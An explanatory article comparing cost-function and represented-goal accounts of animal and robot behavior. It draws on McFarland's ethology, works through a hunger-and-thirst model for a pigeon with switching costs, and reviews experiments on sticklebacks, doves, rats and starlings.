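# Cost functions and represented goals as explanations of behavior in animals and robots

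## Reaching an end state with and without a represented goal

Biologists, psychologists and roboticists explain in two main ways how an animal or machine reaches the state it needs to be in. They may attribute to it a represented goal, an internal state that stands for the outcome and helps guide its behavior toward it. Or they may attribute to it a cost function, a rule that gives the cost of each activity in its present condition and surroundings, and a tendency to do whatever lowers that cost fastest.

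A thirsty pigeon at a pond drinks for a while and stops at about the point where its water deficit is gone. If the bird has a represented goal, something in its brain stands for the condition of having enough water, and the bird keeps drinking until its actual condition matches. With only a cost function, it can stop at the same point without representing that condition. Dehydration is dangerous, so while the deficit is large, drinking lowers the pigeon's costs faster than anything else it could do. Each swallow reduces the deficit, and with it the value of the next swallow, until feeding or watching for hawks would lower costs faster and the bird moves on. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

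David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist (a biologist who studies animal behavior), argued for the cost account. Reviewing his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008) in Times Higher Education, one critic remarked that he had treated animals as machines and machines as animals for so long that he seemed to distinguish them mainly out of politeness to the reader. His position on goals was controversial among his colleagues. The philosopher Alan Montefiore and the physiologist Denis Noble edited *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate that grew out of two decades of Oxford seminars, and put McFarland's chapter first because so much of the discussion had centered on it. In their introduction, they admit that some of the contributors found his views "rather extreme", but suspect that many working scientists take something like those views for granted without stating them.

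McFarland applied the idea to robots in *Intelligent behavior in animals and robots* (McFarland and Bösser, 1993), written with Thomas Bösser, who headed a research group on man-machine systems at the University of Münster. The book treats animals, people and autonomous robots as control systems that have to look after several tasks at once. McFarland and Bösser judge intelligence by what the behavior achieves, whatever mechanism produces it. By this standard, a bee that navigates accurately under a cloudy sky and a moth that gets by with very simple hearing are both intelligent. The chapters on the subject cover rationality, utility and cost, then motivation and goals, and then the architecture of an autonomous robot and learning in animals and machines.

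If we judge intelligence by outcome, saying that an animal has no goal does not imply that it is stupid. Benedict St Johnston, a robotics researcher at Edinburgh, reviewed McFarland and Bösser's book in Times Higher Education's *Tin men in pinnies* (1995). He thought the book started from the idea that intelligence belongs to the behavior of a system in a particular environment, not to the system itself. McFarland and Bösser's imaginary house-cleaning robot therefore needs no sophisticated cognition. Classical artificial intelligence would give the robot one high-level goal, a clean house, and have it work out how to achieve that. McFarland and Bösser instead give it many simple skills that together produce a clean house, so the problem becomes deciding what to do and when. St Johnston was not convinced. He pointed out that washing dishes and cleaning windows were still far beyond the robots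 of the day, and that the book describes the behavior of a real robot only on its last page. The book argues for a way to design such a machine but offers very little evidence that the design would work.

### McFarland's grades of purposive behavior

McFarland sorted systems that reach an end state by what they have inside them. Man Without Qualities' *Guilty Robots* (2009) reproduces part of a review that gives his definitions from *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008). The lowest two kinds of system don't need an end state. At the bottom are machines that merely react to elements of their surroundings. Slightly above them are systems that show stigmergy, where earlier behavior changes the local environment and those changes directly produce the next behavior. The usual example is a termite that drops its mud where there is already mud.

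The grades that involve an end state are easiest to compare in a single machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that has to get to its charging dock when its battery is running down.

A *goal-achieving* system can change its behavior when it reaches a certain goal, for instance by stopping. A very basic robot vacuum cleaner could work this way, wandering at random and halting if its contacts happen to touch the dock. It differs from a purely reactive machine only in this change on arrival, and nothing in it makes arrival more likely.

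A *goal-seeking* system works toward a goal, in McFarland's words, "without the goal being represented within the system". Suppose the vacuum cleaner has two light sensors, its dock has a lamp, and it is wired to turn toward whichever side is brighter. It approaches the dock from anywhere in the room and recovers if someone kicks it off course. The wiring contains a rule for turning but no state that represents being at the dock.

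Behavior of this kind can look cleverer than it is. *Portia*, a spider that hunts other animals, makes long detours around obstacles, during which it has to lose sight of its prey. It seems to scan the terrain carefully before it sets off, as if planning a route. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports that the psychologist Louise Barrett interprets the experiments as showing no planning. In her view, the spider picks its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb that depends on whether it sees horizontal lines, and the rule happens to carry it along the most direct path. If Barrett is right, *Portia* is goal-seeking in McFarland's sense.

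A *goal-directed* system has a representation of the goal that informs what it does. This vacuum cleaner stores the dock's position on a map, compares it with its own position and works out a route. If someone carries it into another room, where no lamp is visible, it still sets off in the right direction. Without the stored position, it would have no destination, even with its motors, sensors and wiring unchanged.

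*Intentional* behavior is narrower than goal-directed behavior. Montefiore and Noble describe it as the more specific of the two, and the debate they edited treats them as separate topics. In the everyday sense, behavior is intentional when the agent means to bring the outcome about. The person who notices the dying battery and carries the machine to its dock wants it charged, believes that the dock will charge it, and acts for that reason. A stored map position involves neither a want nor a belief. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, partly because philosophers also use "intentional" in a technical sense for any state that is *about* something, which includes a map position. Okasha, summarizing the ethological debate, merges the two categories by describing the goal-directed behavior that ethologists look for as behavior that stems from states resembling beliefs and desires.

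If the pigeon at the pond has only a cost function, it is goal-achieving or goal-seeking. It reliably eliminates its deficit and then changes its behavior. Whether it is anything more depends on what counts as a representation.

### What makes an inner state a representation

McFarland took this up with the philosopher Peter Lanz in *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995). They propose that information is an objective commodity that exists in the world whether or not anything uses it. A representation presupposes design and requires a user, meaning a system that accesses the information and does something with it. The concentration of a pigeon's blood carries information about how much water the bird lacks, much as tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but on this account it represents nothing unless some part of the bird is built to use it.

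A pigeon's brain could keep an accurate running measure of its water deficit, and drinking could depend on that measure at every moment, without any state in the bird representing the condition in which the deficit is zero. Similarly, a fuel gauge represents the amount of petrol in the tank but not a full tank, and a car with a working gauge does not have the goal of being filled up. The two accounts of drinking disagree about whether the bird represents the outcome, so showing that it represents its current deficit would not decide between them.

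McFarland also held that a representation is *explicit* only if some physical thing bears the information, its user can be identified, and the information is more than part of a procedure. The vacuum cleaner with the map meets these conditions, since the stored coordinates bear the information and the route-planning program uses it. The one that turns toward the lamp does not, because "go to the dock" is only an engineer's description of what its wiring achieves.

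Lanz and McFarland hold that a goal appears different to the agent, to its designer and to a naive observer. The engineer who designed the lamp-following robot wanted a machine that keeps itself charged, while the owner who watches it cross the carpet says that it wants to go home. Neither account describes anything stored in the robot. For animals, McFarland and Bösser treat evolution as the designer, so a biologist can say that drinking serves to keep a pigeon alive before anyone has established whether the pigeon has a goal of its own.

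### Two senses of "goal-directed"

Many biologists and philosophers use "goal-directed" far more broadly than McFarland did. Okasha discusses two of them, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel.

Mayr wanted a respectable way to talk about purpose in living things without suggesting that the future causes the present. He called a process goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint and it stops when it gets there. By "program" he mainly meant instructions written in DNA, though he allowed that learning can modify some programs. This definition covers a bacterium swimming toward oxygen, a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, the formation of an embryo's layers and the regulation of body temperature.

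Nagel defined goal-directedness in terms of what a system does. He did not think a hidden program could be the test, because nobody can see it and people seem to recognize goal-directed processes without looking inside. On his definition, a goal-directed system must have *plasticity*, so that it can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points, and *persistence*, so that internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. His standard example was the human body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. With these two properties alone, a marble that rolls down the side of a bowl and comes to rest at the bottom would count as goal-directed, which Nagel thought absurd. He therefore added a third and rather obscure requirement, *orthogonality*, to exclude results that follow simply from physical law.

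Some writers still use "goal-directed" in this looser sense, to mean reliably reaching an end state. Tugby (2024) applies the term to thermostats, speed governors and heat-seeking missiles, and finds it natural to say that a falcon's behavior is directed toward catching prey and that a kidney has the goal of moderating the blood's water content. Ethologists themselves use the term inconsistently. According to *Behavior Chain*, a reference page on mouse behavior, ethologists call the successive steps of feeding or mating "goal directed" because each step brings about a change in stimuli, at which point the animal moves to the next. In McFarland's terms, such behavior is only goal-achieving.

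Part of the difficulty is that the word "goal" is ambiguous. *Goals and targets*, a paper on how infants follow other people's actions, uses it for the outcome to which an action is directed and states that it does not mean a mental representation. In that usage, the pigeon's drinking can have a goal whether or not the pigeon represents it.

A biologist of Mayr's school and an ethologist of the strict school could agree on every fact about an insect's flight to a lamp and still disagree about whether to call it goal-directed. Suppose the biologist calls it goal-directed, and the ethologist calls it a hardwired instinct, which she contrasts with goal-directed behavior. The biologist shows that the insect comes back when blown off course and follows the lamp when it is moved. The ethologist replies that a fixed rule for turning toward light would produce the same behavior, and asks whether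 any state in the insect represents arrival at the lamp. The biologist never claimed that one does, and he finds the question a strange one to ask about an insect.

McFarland's view invites the same misunderstanding. Okasha reports that in 1989 he denied that even human behavior is genuinely goal-directed. Someone with the loose sense in mind will take him to be denying that people reliably reach end states, such as getting to the shops. McFarland was denying what Mayr called "purposive" behavior, in which the organism has a mental representation of the goal and acts in order to attain it. Mayr thought such behavior common in mammals and birds. He also counted behavior without a represented goal as goal-directed, whereas McFarland used the term only for behavior with one.

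There is a real disagreement here about whether the loose sense picks out anything definite. Montefiore and Noble warn against reducing it to a quarrel about words, and observe that scientists in particular are tempted to soften real disagreements by treating them as differences in terminology. An example from the philosopher Larry Wright, whose biological details Okasha corrects, shows the difficulty. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day, mainly in response to light. The advantage they gain is probably something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. Their movements fit both the goal of a constant level of light and the goal of safety. A salmon whose natal stream has dried up raises a different problem, because it still seems to be heading for something, but there is no longer any end state for it to reach.

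Okasha concludes from such cases that behavior alone is far from enough to determine the goal. He argues that if goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world, goal-directed processes must share some internal mechanism, and the best candidate is an inner representation of the goal that helps to cause the process. This brings the loose sense much closer to the strict one, although his notion of representation is more permissive than the ethologists'. The representation does not have to be conscious, and it could belong to a subsystem that has nothing like beliefs or desires. He leaves open whether the regulation of body temperature or the growth of a tadpole would still qualify. If they did not, he would rather say that "goal-directed" does not name a natural kind and that people project goals onto processes that merely look purposeful.

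Montefiore and Noble's seminars had met the same problem from the other direction. The participants looked for a distinction clear enough that detailed observation could classify any piece of behavior as goal-directed or not, and as intentional or not. The editors write that they did not find one, if one exists, and that by the end they were more inclined to ask why anyone needs such concepts to explain what animals and people do.

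## How a cost function chooses what to do next

A hungry and thirsty pigeon cannot eat and drink at the same time. If it has no represented goal, something else has to determine which activity comes first, how long it lasts and when the bird switches. McFarland and his colleagues worked out in the 1970s how a cost function could do this. McFarland's *Decision making in animals* (1977) starts from the premise that an animal has to decide when to feed, court and sleep to give itself the best chance of surviving and reproducing. He argued that a biologist can state the best strategy mathematically and then compare it with what the animal does. Richard Sibly and McFarland had taken a similar approach a year earlier in *On the fitness of behavior sequences* (1976), and McFarland and Alasdair Houston developed it at book length in *Quantitative Ethology* (1981).

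### States, activities and paths

The model starts with the animal's internal state. Suppose that only hunger and thirst matter to a pigeon, and that each is a deficit, the amount of food or water the pigeon lacks. Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, suggests that a rough measure of hunger is how much the animal would eat now if food were unlimited. The two deficits fix a point on a graph, with hunger on the horizontal axis and thirst on the vertical axis. A pigeon with 10 units of hunger and 6 of thirst is at (10, 6), and a pigeon that lacks nothing is at the origin. Each further need adds another axis. McFarland and Houston called the whole graph a state space.

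If feeding removes one unit of hunger a minute and drinking removes two units of thirst a minute, feeding moves the pigeon's point left on the graph and drinking moves it down twice as fast. The bird's behavior over time traces a path. To get from (10, 6) to the origin, the bird has to feed for ten minutes and drink for three, so every path that wastes no time takes 13 minutes. These paths differ only in how the bird orders and divides its feeding and drinking.

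The cost function gives a cost per minute at every point along the path. This cost depends on behavior and surroundings as well as the size of the deficits. A pigeon with its head down at a pond is easier for a hawk to catch than one on a roof. The same water deficit is a greater threat in a desert than in a marsh, because the next drink may be a long way off. For an animal, "cost" means a real loss of fitness, so one function can cover both hunger and the risk of predation. McNamara, Houston and Collins similarly use reproductive value, roughly the number of descendants an animal can still expect to leave, as a common currency for comparing actions.

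The total cost of a path is the cost per minute added up over its duration. The best path is the one with the lowest total, and the best next action is the first one on that path. For one simple and plausible cost function, the pigeon does not have to survey every possible path before it takes a sip.

### The rule for squared deficits

Write x₁ for hunger and x₂ for thirst, and suppose that the cost per minute is

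C = k₁x₁² + k₂x₂²

where the weights k₁ and k₂ reflect how dangerous each deficit is. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, use this function with equal weights and trace it to earlier models, including Sibly and McFarland's. Squaring makes a unit of relief worth more when the deficit is large. With a weight of 1, reducing hunger from 10 to 9 lowers the cost per minute by 19, while reducing it from 2 to 1 lowers it by only 3.

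Let feeding reduce hunger at a rate r₁ and drinking reduce thirst at a rate r₂. If the pigeon feeds for a very short time t, its hunger falls from x₁ to x₁ − r₁t. The hunger part of the cost becomes k₁(x₁ − r₁t)², which multiplies out to k₁x₁² − 2k₁r₁x₁t plus a term in t² that is small enough to ignore. Feeding therefore lowers the cost at a rate of 2k₁r₁x₁. By the same reasoning, drinking lowers it at a rate of 2k₂r₂x₂. The 2 appears in both expressions and makes no difference to the comparison, which leaves one index for each activity:

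index of activity i = kᵢ · rᵢ · xᵢ

An activity's index is the weight of the deficit it reduces, times the deficit's present size, times the speed at which the activity reduces it. The activity with the larger index lowers the cost faster.

With this cost function, doing whatever lowers the cost fastest now is also the best way to begin, though this isn't true of every cost function. If a path has a short bout of feeding immediately before an equally short bout of drinking, reversing the two brings the bird to the same state at the same time, so the rest of the path costs the same. The only difference is the cost during the two bouts, which is lower if the bout that reduces the cost more comes first. Reversing the bouts therefore improves any path that puts the smaller index first, and the only path that no reversal can improve is the one that always follows the larger index.

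As the pigeon drinks, its thirst falls, and the index for drinking falls with it until the two indices are equal. If the bird went on drinking past this point, feeding would have the larger index. If it switched to feeding and stayed there, drinking would soon have the larger one. The best it can do is divide its time so that the indices fall together. If it feeds for a fraction f of the time, the feeding index falls at a rate of k₁r₁²f and the drinking index at k₂r₂²(1 − f). Setting these equal gives

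f = k₂r₂² / (k₁r₁² + k₂r₂²)

Once the indices are level, the faster the bird can drink, the less of its time it should spend drinking, because a short drink is enough to keep thirst level with hunger.

According to *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck halfway between food and water. Under the rule, eating and drinking are equally good at that moment, and a mouthful of one makes the other more valuable, so the animal has no reason to stay where it is. But the rule doesn't pick between them, and a mechanism with no randomness could stall. Marshall and colleagues avoided this deadlock by giving their simulated animal slightly unequal deficits at the start, 10 and 10.1.

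The bird balances its needs because of the shape of the cost function. When cost rises faster than the deficit, one large deficit is worse than two moderate ones. For example, if the deficits are squared and weighted equally, deficits of 8 and 8 cost 128 a minute, while deficits of 12 and 4 cost 160, even though both total 16 units. Reducing the larger deficit therefore lowers the cost most. As that deficit shrinks, it becomes less urgent, and the other need gains relative priority.

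If costs instead rise in proportion to the deficit, each unit removed lowers the cost by the same amount, however many remain. Like the first pigeon, this one does whatever lowers its costs fastest, but it would finish the activity with the larger k·r before starting the other, rather than dividing its attention between them.

### A hungry and thirsty pigeon

If both weights are 1, the pigeon at (10, 6) has an index of 1 × 1 × 10 = 10 for feeding and 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 for drinking. It drinks first, even though its hunger is the larger deficit, because drinking reduces thirst twice as fast as feeding reduces hunger.

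After half a minute the bird's thirst is down to 5 and both indices are 10. The formula now gives f = 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, so in each minute the bird feeds for about 48 seconds and drinks for about 12. Hunger falls by 0.8 units a minute and thirst by 0.4, which keeps hunger at twice thirst. Both reach zero after another 12.5 minutes, 13 minutes from the start.

In the first half-minute, hunger stays at 10 and contributes 100 × 0.5 = 50 units of cost, while thirst falls from 6 to 5 and contributes about 15.2. In the remaining 12.5 minutes, thirst is always half of hunger, so the cost per minute is 1.25 times the square of hunger. Hunger falls steadily from 10 to 0 during this time, which adds about 520.8 units and brings the total cost of the path to 586.

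A controller that gives thirst absolute priority makes the bird drink until thirst is zero and then feed until hunger is zero. This takes 13 minutes, the same as the balanced path, and the bird eats and drinks the same amounts, but the total cost is higher. For the first three minutes, hunger stays at 10 and adds 100 a minute to the cost, while the falling thirst adds 36 in all, for a total of 336. The ten minutes of feeding add another 333.3, bringing the total to about 669, which is 14% more than the balanced path. Giving hunger priority is worse still, at about 729, because the bird stays fully thirsty through ten minutes of feeding instead of fully hungry through three minutes of drinking.

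After three minutes, the balancing bird is at (8, 4), where the cost is 80 a minute, and the thirst-first bird is at (10, 0), where it is 100. After eight minutes they are at (4, 2) and (5, 0), with costs of 20 and 25. The balancing bird's cost is never higher than the other's. This holds whenever the cost is based on squared deficits and the deficits do not grow. However many minutes the bird has spent feeding and drinking, the cost is lowest if it has divided them so that the indices are as nearly equal as the time allows. The rule keeps the bird at that division throughout.

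This matters if something may interrupt the bird, such as a hawk or nightfall. Marshall and colleagues end each simulated bout at a random moment and score the animal on its remaining deficits, whereas the calculation above adds up costs over time. In their model, the two weights are equal, and so are the two rates. When changing activity costs nothing, the best strategy is to head straight for the line where the deficits are equal, which they call the switching line, and then stay on it. The pigeon's line has a different slope only because the pigeon drinks faster than it eats.

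The pigeon can follow the rule using its two current deficits, two weights and two rates, without planning a path. Neither need has absolute priority, so the bird trades one off against the other, and a small change in either deficit can change what it does next.

### The animal's own version of the costs

So far, the weights in the pigeon's head have matched the real dangers of hunger and thirst, but they don't have to. The bird's fitness depends on the cost function, which the environment and natural selection determine. McFarland distinguished this from the *goal function*, the individual's inner counterpart of it, which the bird uses to choose. Despite its name, a goal function need not represent any end state. In the pigeon, it might be two weights built into how strongly each deficit drives behavior.

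Suppose the pigeon moves to a drier place, where the same water deficit is four times as dangerous. The real cost per minute is now x₁² + 4x₂², but the bird still weights hunger and thirst equally. It therefore behaves exactly as before, drinking for half a minute and then feeding 80% of the time. This behavior is still optimal under the bird's own goal function, but its real cost is 944 units. A bird whose weights matched the new conditions would drink for almost two and a half minutes before feeding, until its thirst was down to 1.25, and then feed about 94% of the time. Its real cost would be about 757 units, so the first bird's cost is roughly a quarter higher.

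Over many generations, selection should reduce a gap like this. Birds whose weights better match the real dangers leave more offspring, and if the environment stays the same for long enough, the inherited goal function should come to resemble the cost function. If the environment changes quickly, the two functions remain different. Grafen describes a view, shared by many biologists, that selection has made animals efficient optimizers in their ancestors' environments. In an artificial environment, an animal may still be optimizing something, but it may have little to do with fitness. The difference can be extreme on a farm, where the farmer controls or prevents breeding.

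*Utility* is the value of an option to an animal, as shown by the animal's choices. Lowering a cost and raising a utility describe the same choice, and the drop in cost that an activity brings can also be called a gain or a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, for example, defines reward as the reduction of a drive. Utility differs from cost and reward in how biologists determine it. They can observe a pigeon's behavior but not the weights in its cost function, so McFarland and Houston proposed working backward from the behavior to what the animal must be optimizing, a method they called the *inverse optimality approach*.

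A biologist who knows the pigeon's two rates and sees the bird keep its hunger at twice its thirst can work out the weights. The indices must be equal along that line, so k₁ × 1 × 2 = k₂ × 2 × 1, and the two weights are the same. She would get the same answer in the dry place, although the real weights there are 1 and 4, because her method recovers the goal function. To learn the cost function, she would need other evidence, such as how often pigeons die at different degrees of dehydration.

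Choices also do not fully determine the goal function. Doubling both weights would not change what the pigeon does, so we can infer only their ratio from its behavior. Taking the square root of the whole cost would not change its behavior either, because the path with the lowest cost at every moment also has the lowest square root of the cost. Marshall and colleagues similarly note that minimizing their squared penalty is the same as minimizing the straight-line distance between the animal's state and its target.

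Grafen observes that economists leave the consumer's utility function almost completely unspecified so that it can describe any reasonable behavior. He contrasts this with most biological models of behavior sequences, in which researchers assume what the animal is maximizing and then ask how its behavior achieves that. He prefers the economists' approach for studies of animal welfare, because a researcher may want to establish that play is extremely important to an animal without any idea why a liking for play would be adaptive.

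### When changing activity has a cost

The balancing pigeon alternates between food and water every few seconds. This takes little effort if the grain lies beside the pond, but if the grain is in the next field, the bird would spend most of its day flying. Grafen gives the example of a captive animal that must push open a heavy door to reach its food. To eat for half an hour, the animal has to push the door once if it eats in one session and three times if it eats in ten-minute bouts.

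Add a fixed charge to the pigeon's total every time it changes from one activity to the other. Perfect balancing is now out of the question, since it involves an unlimited number of changes. The bird has to choose how many changes to make and when to make them. For each number of changes there is a best schedule:

| Changes | Best schedule, in minutes | Cost of the deficits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | drink 3, feed 10 | 669.3 |
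| 2 | drink 1.75, feed 10, drink 1.25 | 606.8 |
| 3 | drink 1.33, feed 6.67, drink 1.67, feed 3.33 | 595.3 |
| no limit | drink 0.5, then feed 80% of the time | 586.0 |

Most of the benefit of balancing comes from the first extra change. Returning for a second drink saves 62.5 units, and a third change saves less than 12 more. If each change adds 20 units, the totals for one, two and three changes are about 689, 647 and 655, so the pigeon should drink, eat its fill and return to the pond once. If each change adds 70 units, the totals are about 739, 747 and 805, so it should drink until its thirst is gone and then feed until its hunger is gone.

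This must happen whenever the charge for a change is more than about 83 units. No schedule can bring the cost of the deficits below 586, which is about 83 less than under the schedule that changes only once, so even one extra change would add more than it could save. The exact turning point in this example is lower, at 62.5, because that is the most a second change can save. Three or more changes add at least two extra charges and save at most 83 units, so they are worthwhile only if the charge is below 42.

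The thirst-first controller, which was 14% worse than balancing when changes carried no penalty, is therefore the best possible controller when the penalty is large. The bird stays at the pond until it has drunk all it needs, ignoring food, only because of the penalty for changing. Someone watching might conclude that it was determined to finish or that thirst outranked hunger, but thirst and hunger have equal weights, and the bird has no commitment to finishing anything.

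When changing activities has a cost, the pigeon can no longer find the best schedule by comparing two indices at each moment. It also has to consider whether the later benefit of changing now will outweigh that cost. One shortcut is to keep doing the same thing until the alternative is better by some margin. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) shows how such a margin arises in reinforcement learning, where software learns from a reward signal which actions to take. Its agents choose among "options", courses of action that each last several steps. Including a switching cost in the reward adds a constant to the comparison between the current option and the others, and a larger constant makes the agent more likely to continue with its current option.

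Marshall and colleagues looked for a mechanism that an animal might plausibly have. Their simulated animal moves between a source of food and a source of water and can reduce neither deficit on the way, so it loses time whenever it switches. The cost of that lost time depends on how large the deficits are when the animal switches. For the pigeon, a one-minute flight would add 136 units of cost at the start, when its deficits are (10, 6), but only 5 when they are (2, 1). The motivation for each activity depends on the corresponding deficit but can vary somewhat independently of it, and the animal always heads for the activity with the stronger motivation.

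In an earlier version of this model, by Houston and Brian Sumida, motivation had positive feedback, which tends to keep the animal doing what it is already doing. Marshall and colleagues added *cross inhibition*, in which each motivation suppresses the other. With feedback alone, their animal switched regularly and often. With both, it switched less often, its bouts became irregular, and it had smaller deficits when the interruption came. This happens because strong enough suppression keeps one motivation high and the other low, so small changes in the deficits no longer change which is higher.

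Marshall and colleagues varied the travel time and the rate of interruption, each over a tenfold range, and cross inhibition was part of the best solution in every combination they tried. Its exact strength was not critical. The penalty stayed within 3% of the lowest they found across a broad range of settings with strong cross inhibition, while the gap between the best and worst settings averaged over 12%. These figures compare only settings of one kind of mechanism. The researchers did not work out the best strategy for an animal without that mechanism's limits, so they cannot say how close the simulated animal comes to it.

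The equations for the animal's motivations do not include travel time, so the animal never calculates the cost of a journey. It switches less often only because its two motivations suppress each other. If real animals work in a similar way, a biologist could accurately describe their behavior as weighing the cost of changing without finding any calculation of that cost in the brain.

### What the model takes for granted

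The rule needs the correct rates. The pigeon at (10, 6) drinks first because drinking removes two units of thirst a minute. If it acted as though drinking removed only one, the index for drinking would be 6, and it would start with four minutes of feeding instead. A wrong rate causes the same error as a wrong weight because the rule multiplies the two. Real rates also vary, because ponds dry up and other birds eat the grain. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) points out that an animal usually cannot be certain of the outcome when it decides, that finding out more takes effort and can be dangerous, and that most animals seem rather poor at reasoning with probabilities.

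The costs also have to add up separately, so that a given level of hunger is equally dangerous however thirsty the bird is. If each deficit makes the other more dangerous, the cost function needs another term, such as m·x₁x₂. Feeding then lowers the cost at a rate of r₁(2k₁x₁ + m·x₂), so thirst becomes a reason to eat as well as to drink. Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the deficits interact, it might be useful for one motivation to strengthen the other instead of suppressing it. They also note that in their model each resource meets only one need. Many foods contain water, which may help explain why animals deprived of both food and water sometimes eat before they drink.

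Each deficit in the example stays constant while the bird attends to something else, whereas a real pigeon keeps getting hungrier as it drinks. Marshall and colleagues make the same simplification and defend it for short stretches of behavior. The example also uses two needs that are easy to measure. Grafen doubts that the same approach can cover everything an animal does, because the internal state is much harder to specify for play or sleep than for hunger. He leaves internal states out of his own model, partly to avoid giving special treatment to activities with an obvious deficit.

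Finally, there are only two activities. Adding more causes little difficulty if each has its own deficit and switching carries no penalty, since the bird needs one index for each activity and does the one with the largest. Penalties for switching and interactions between deficits make the order matter, and the number of possible orders grows very fast. Four activities can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million, even if the animal does each only once. St Johnston objected in his Times Higher Education review that the goal function is complicated and slow to work with even for four activities, and the house-cleaning robot would need far more than four. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* similarly objects that the computing power required by models of animals grows at least exponentially with the complexity of the situation. An animal choosing among dozens of activities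 in this way would need shortcuts.

Models of optimal behavior identify the best path but usually reveal little about which shortcuts animals use. *Back to optimality* (Alonso, Fairbank and Mondragón, 2015) separates the quantity an animal optimizes from the process by which it does so, and treats whether animals behave optimally at all as an open question. Experimenters can at least test the pigeon's rule. If the bird follows it, making food slower to eat should change the balance between hunger and thirst by a specific amount, and moving the grain farther from the pond should make the bird switch between eating and drinking less often.

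## Experiments that measured trade-offs in animals

Rats change activity less often when changing takes more effort. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever for food, which they had to collect from a cup. When the lever was close to the cup, they pressed once or twice before going to eat. The farther the lever was from the cup, the more times they pressed it before each trip. A cost function that includes a penalty for changing activity predicts this result. Other experiments have tested harder cases, such as danger, courtship and different kinds of reward.

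### Feeding after seeing a predator

Milinski and Heller (1978), in *Influence of a predator on the optimal foraging behaviour of sticklebacks*, studied three-spined sticklebacks, small fish that eat water fleas. The densest part of a swarm provides the most food per minute, but a fish feeding in a thinner part should notice an approaching predator more easily. In earlier experiments, Milinski offered sticklebacks a cell whose compartments held different numbers of fleas. The fish could bite at the cell without using up the prey, so he could record which densities they attacked.

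After Milinski and Heller showed sticklebacks a dummy predatory bird, the fish attacked sparser parts of a swarm of prey and so fed more slowly. Milinski and Heller had predicted this change with a mathematical model of costs and benefits. They built the model with Pontryagin's principle, a method from control theory for finding the best course of action over time, and cited Sibly and McFarland for the idea of measuring costs and benefits in terms of fitness.

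The result counts against the simplest cost function for a feeding fish, in which only food per minute matters. But a stickleback that automatically avoided dense prey for a while after seeing a bird would behave the same way without weighing anything. Varying hunger and danger separately would help distinguish these explanations. If the fish trades one off against the other, a hungrier fish should accept more danger, and the trade-off should shift gradually as hunger or danger changes.

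### Taking turns between activities

Much of McFarland's early work was on Barbary doves. In 1966 he and A. B. L'Angellier described drinking that appeared in these birds as they ate their fill, and called it *disinhibition*. On this interpretation, the dove starts to drink because feeding no longer suppresses drinking, and it need not have become thirstier.

McFarland later developed a related idea, *time-sharing*, in which one activity is dominant and its control system sets when the other may occur. If feeding is dominant, a dove drinks during breaks that the feeding system allows and goes back to feeding when the break is over. Moderate changes in thirst do not affect when the breaks come. Under the rule of doing whatever lowers costs fastest, by contrast, thirst can interrupt feeding as soon as it is strong enough.

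Interruptions can show which of two activities is dominant. Suppose a male stickleback is caring for a nest at one end of a tank and finds food at the other, and that nesting is dominant and limits his time away to two minutes. If a barrier traps him for 90 seconds on his way to the food, most of that time is gone and he may turn back. The same delay on his way to the nest should not make him turn around, because feeding doesn't limit his time at the nest. In an experiment that trapped males in a neutral compartment between nest and food, longer interruptions made a male more likely to reverse direction, but only when he had been heading for the subdominant activity.

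The behavior of courting sticklebacks has been harder to interpret. A courting male goes back and forth between the female and his nest, and in 1979 S. Cohen and McFarland proposed time-sharing as the mechanism. Crawford and Colgan (1989), in *Motivational Models of Courtship in Male Threespine Sticklebacks (Gasterosteus Aculeatus)*, reviewed the existing experiments, found theoretical and methodological problems, and tried to correct them in a new test. They showed 18 males either one or three females, with or without eggs in the nest, and interrupted the males as they alternated between courtship and nest care. They used incomplete visits and variation in visit length to judge which activity was dominant.

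Crawford and Colgan compared time-sharing with two other models. In the competition model, the male switches when his motivation for the other activity becomes stronger. In the random model, neither activity controls when the other occurs. They found little support for competition and accepted the random model in 33 of 36 sessions. They suspected that the few remaining signs of time-sharing, some with the female dominant and some with the nest dominant, were artefacts of their procedure.

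Crawford and Colgan accepted the random-switching model by default, whenever their measures failed to support time-sharing or contradicted it, so their results do not show that male sticklebacks switch at random. Still, if time-sharing governed courtship as strongly as the earlier work suggested, they should have found it more often in their larger and more careful test.

Male rats seem to put sex before food. In *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation*, Sachs and Marsan kept 30 males without food for up to six days, then gave them food and a receptive female at the same time. Within half an hour, 25 of the males had ejaculated twice, and 21 of those put off eating until after ejaculation. Brown and McFarland also analyzed sex and feeding in 1979, as a case of time-sharing.

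Food-deprived male rats took longer to begin copulating, but once they had begun, they needed less stimulation to ejaculate for the first time. They could have mated before eating because of a fixed ranking that puts sex above food. The order could also come from a trade-off in which mating was worth more than a meal even to a starving rat, perhaps because food is usually easier to find again than a receptive female. An experiment with only one pair of options could not distinguish these explanations. An experimenter would have to make the female harder to reach, or the food better, and see whether the order ever reversed.

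### Recovering costs from choices

Researchers can also measure a trade-off by adjusting one option until the animal chooses it about as often as the other. They then conclude that the two are worth the same to the animal. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) used this method with European starlings. One cue offered the bird a standard wait for food, which in some experiments was one of two equally likely waits. The other cue offered a single wait, which got shorter when the bird had preferred the standard and longer when it had not. This wait therefore tended toward the length at which the bird was indifferent between the two cues.

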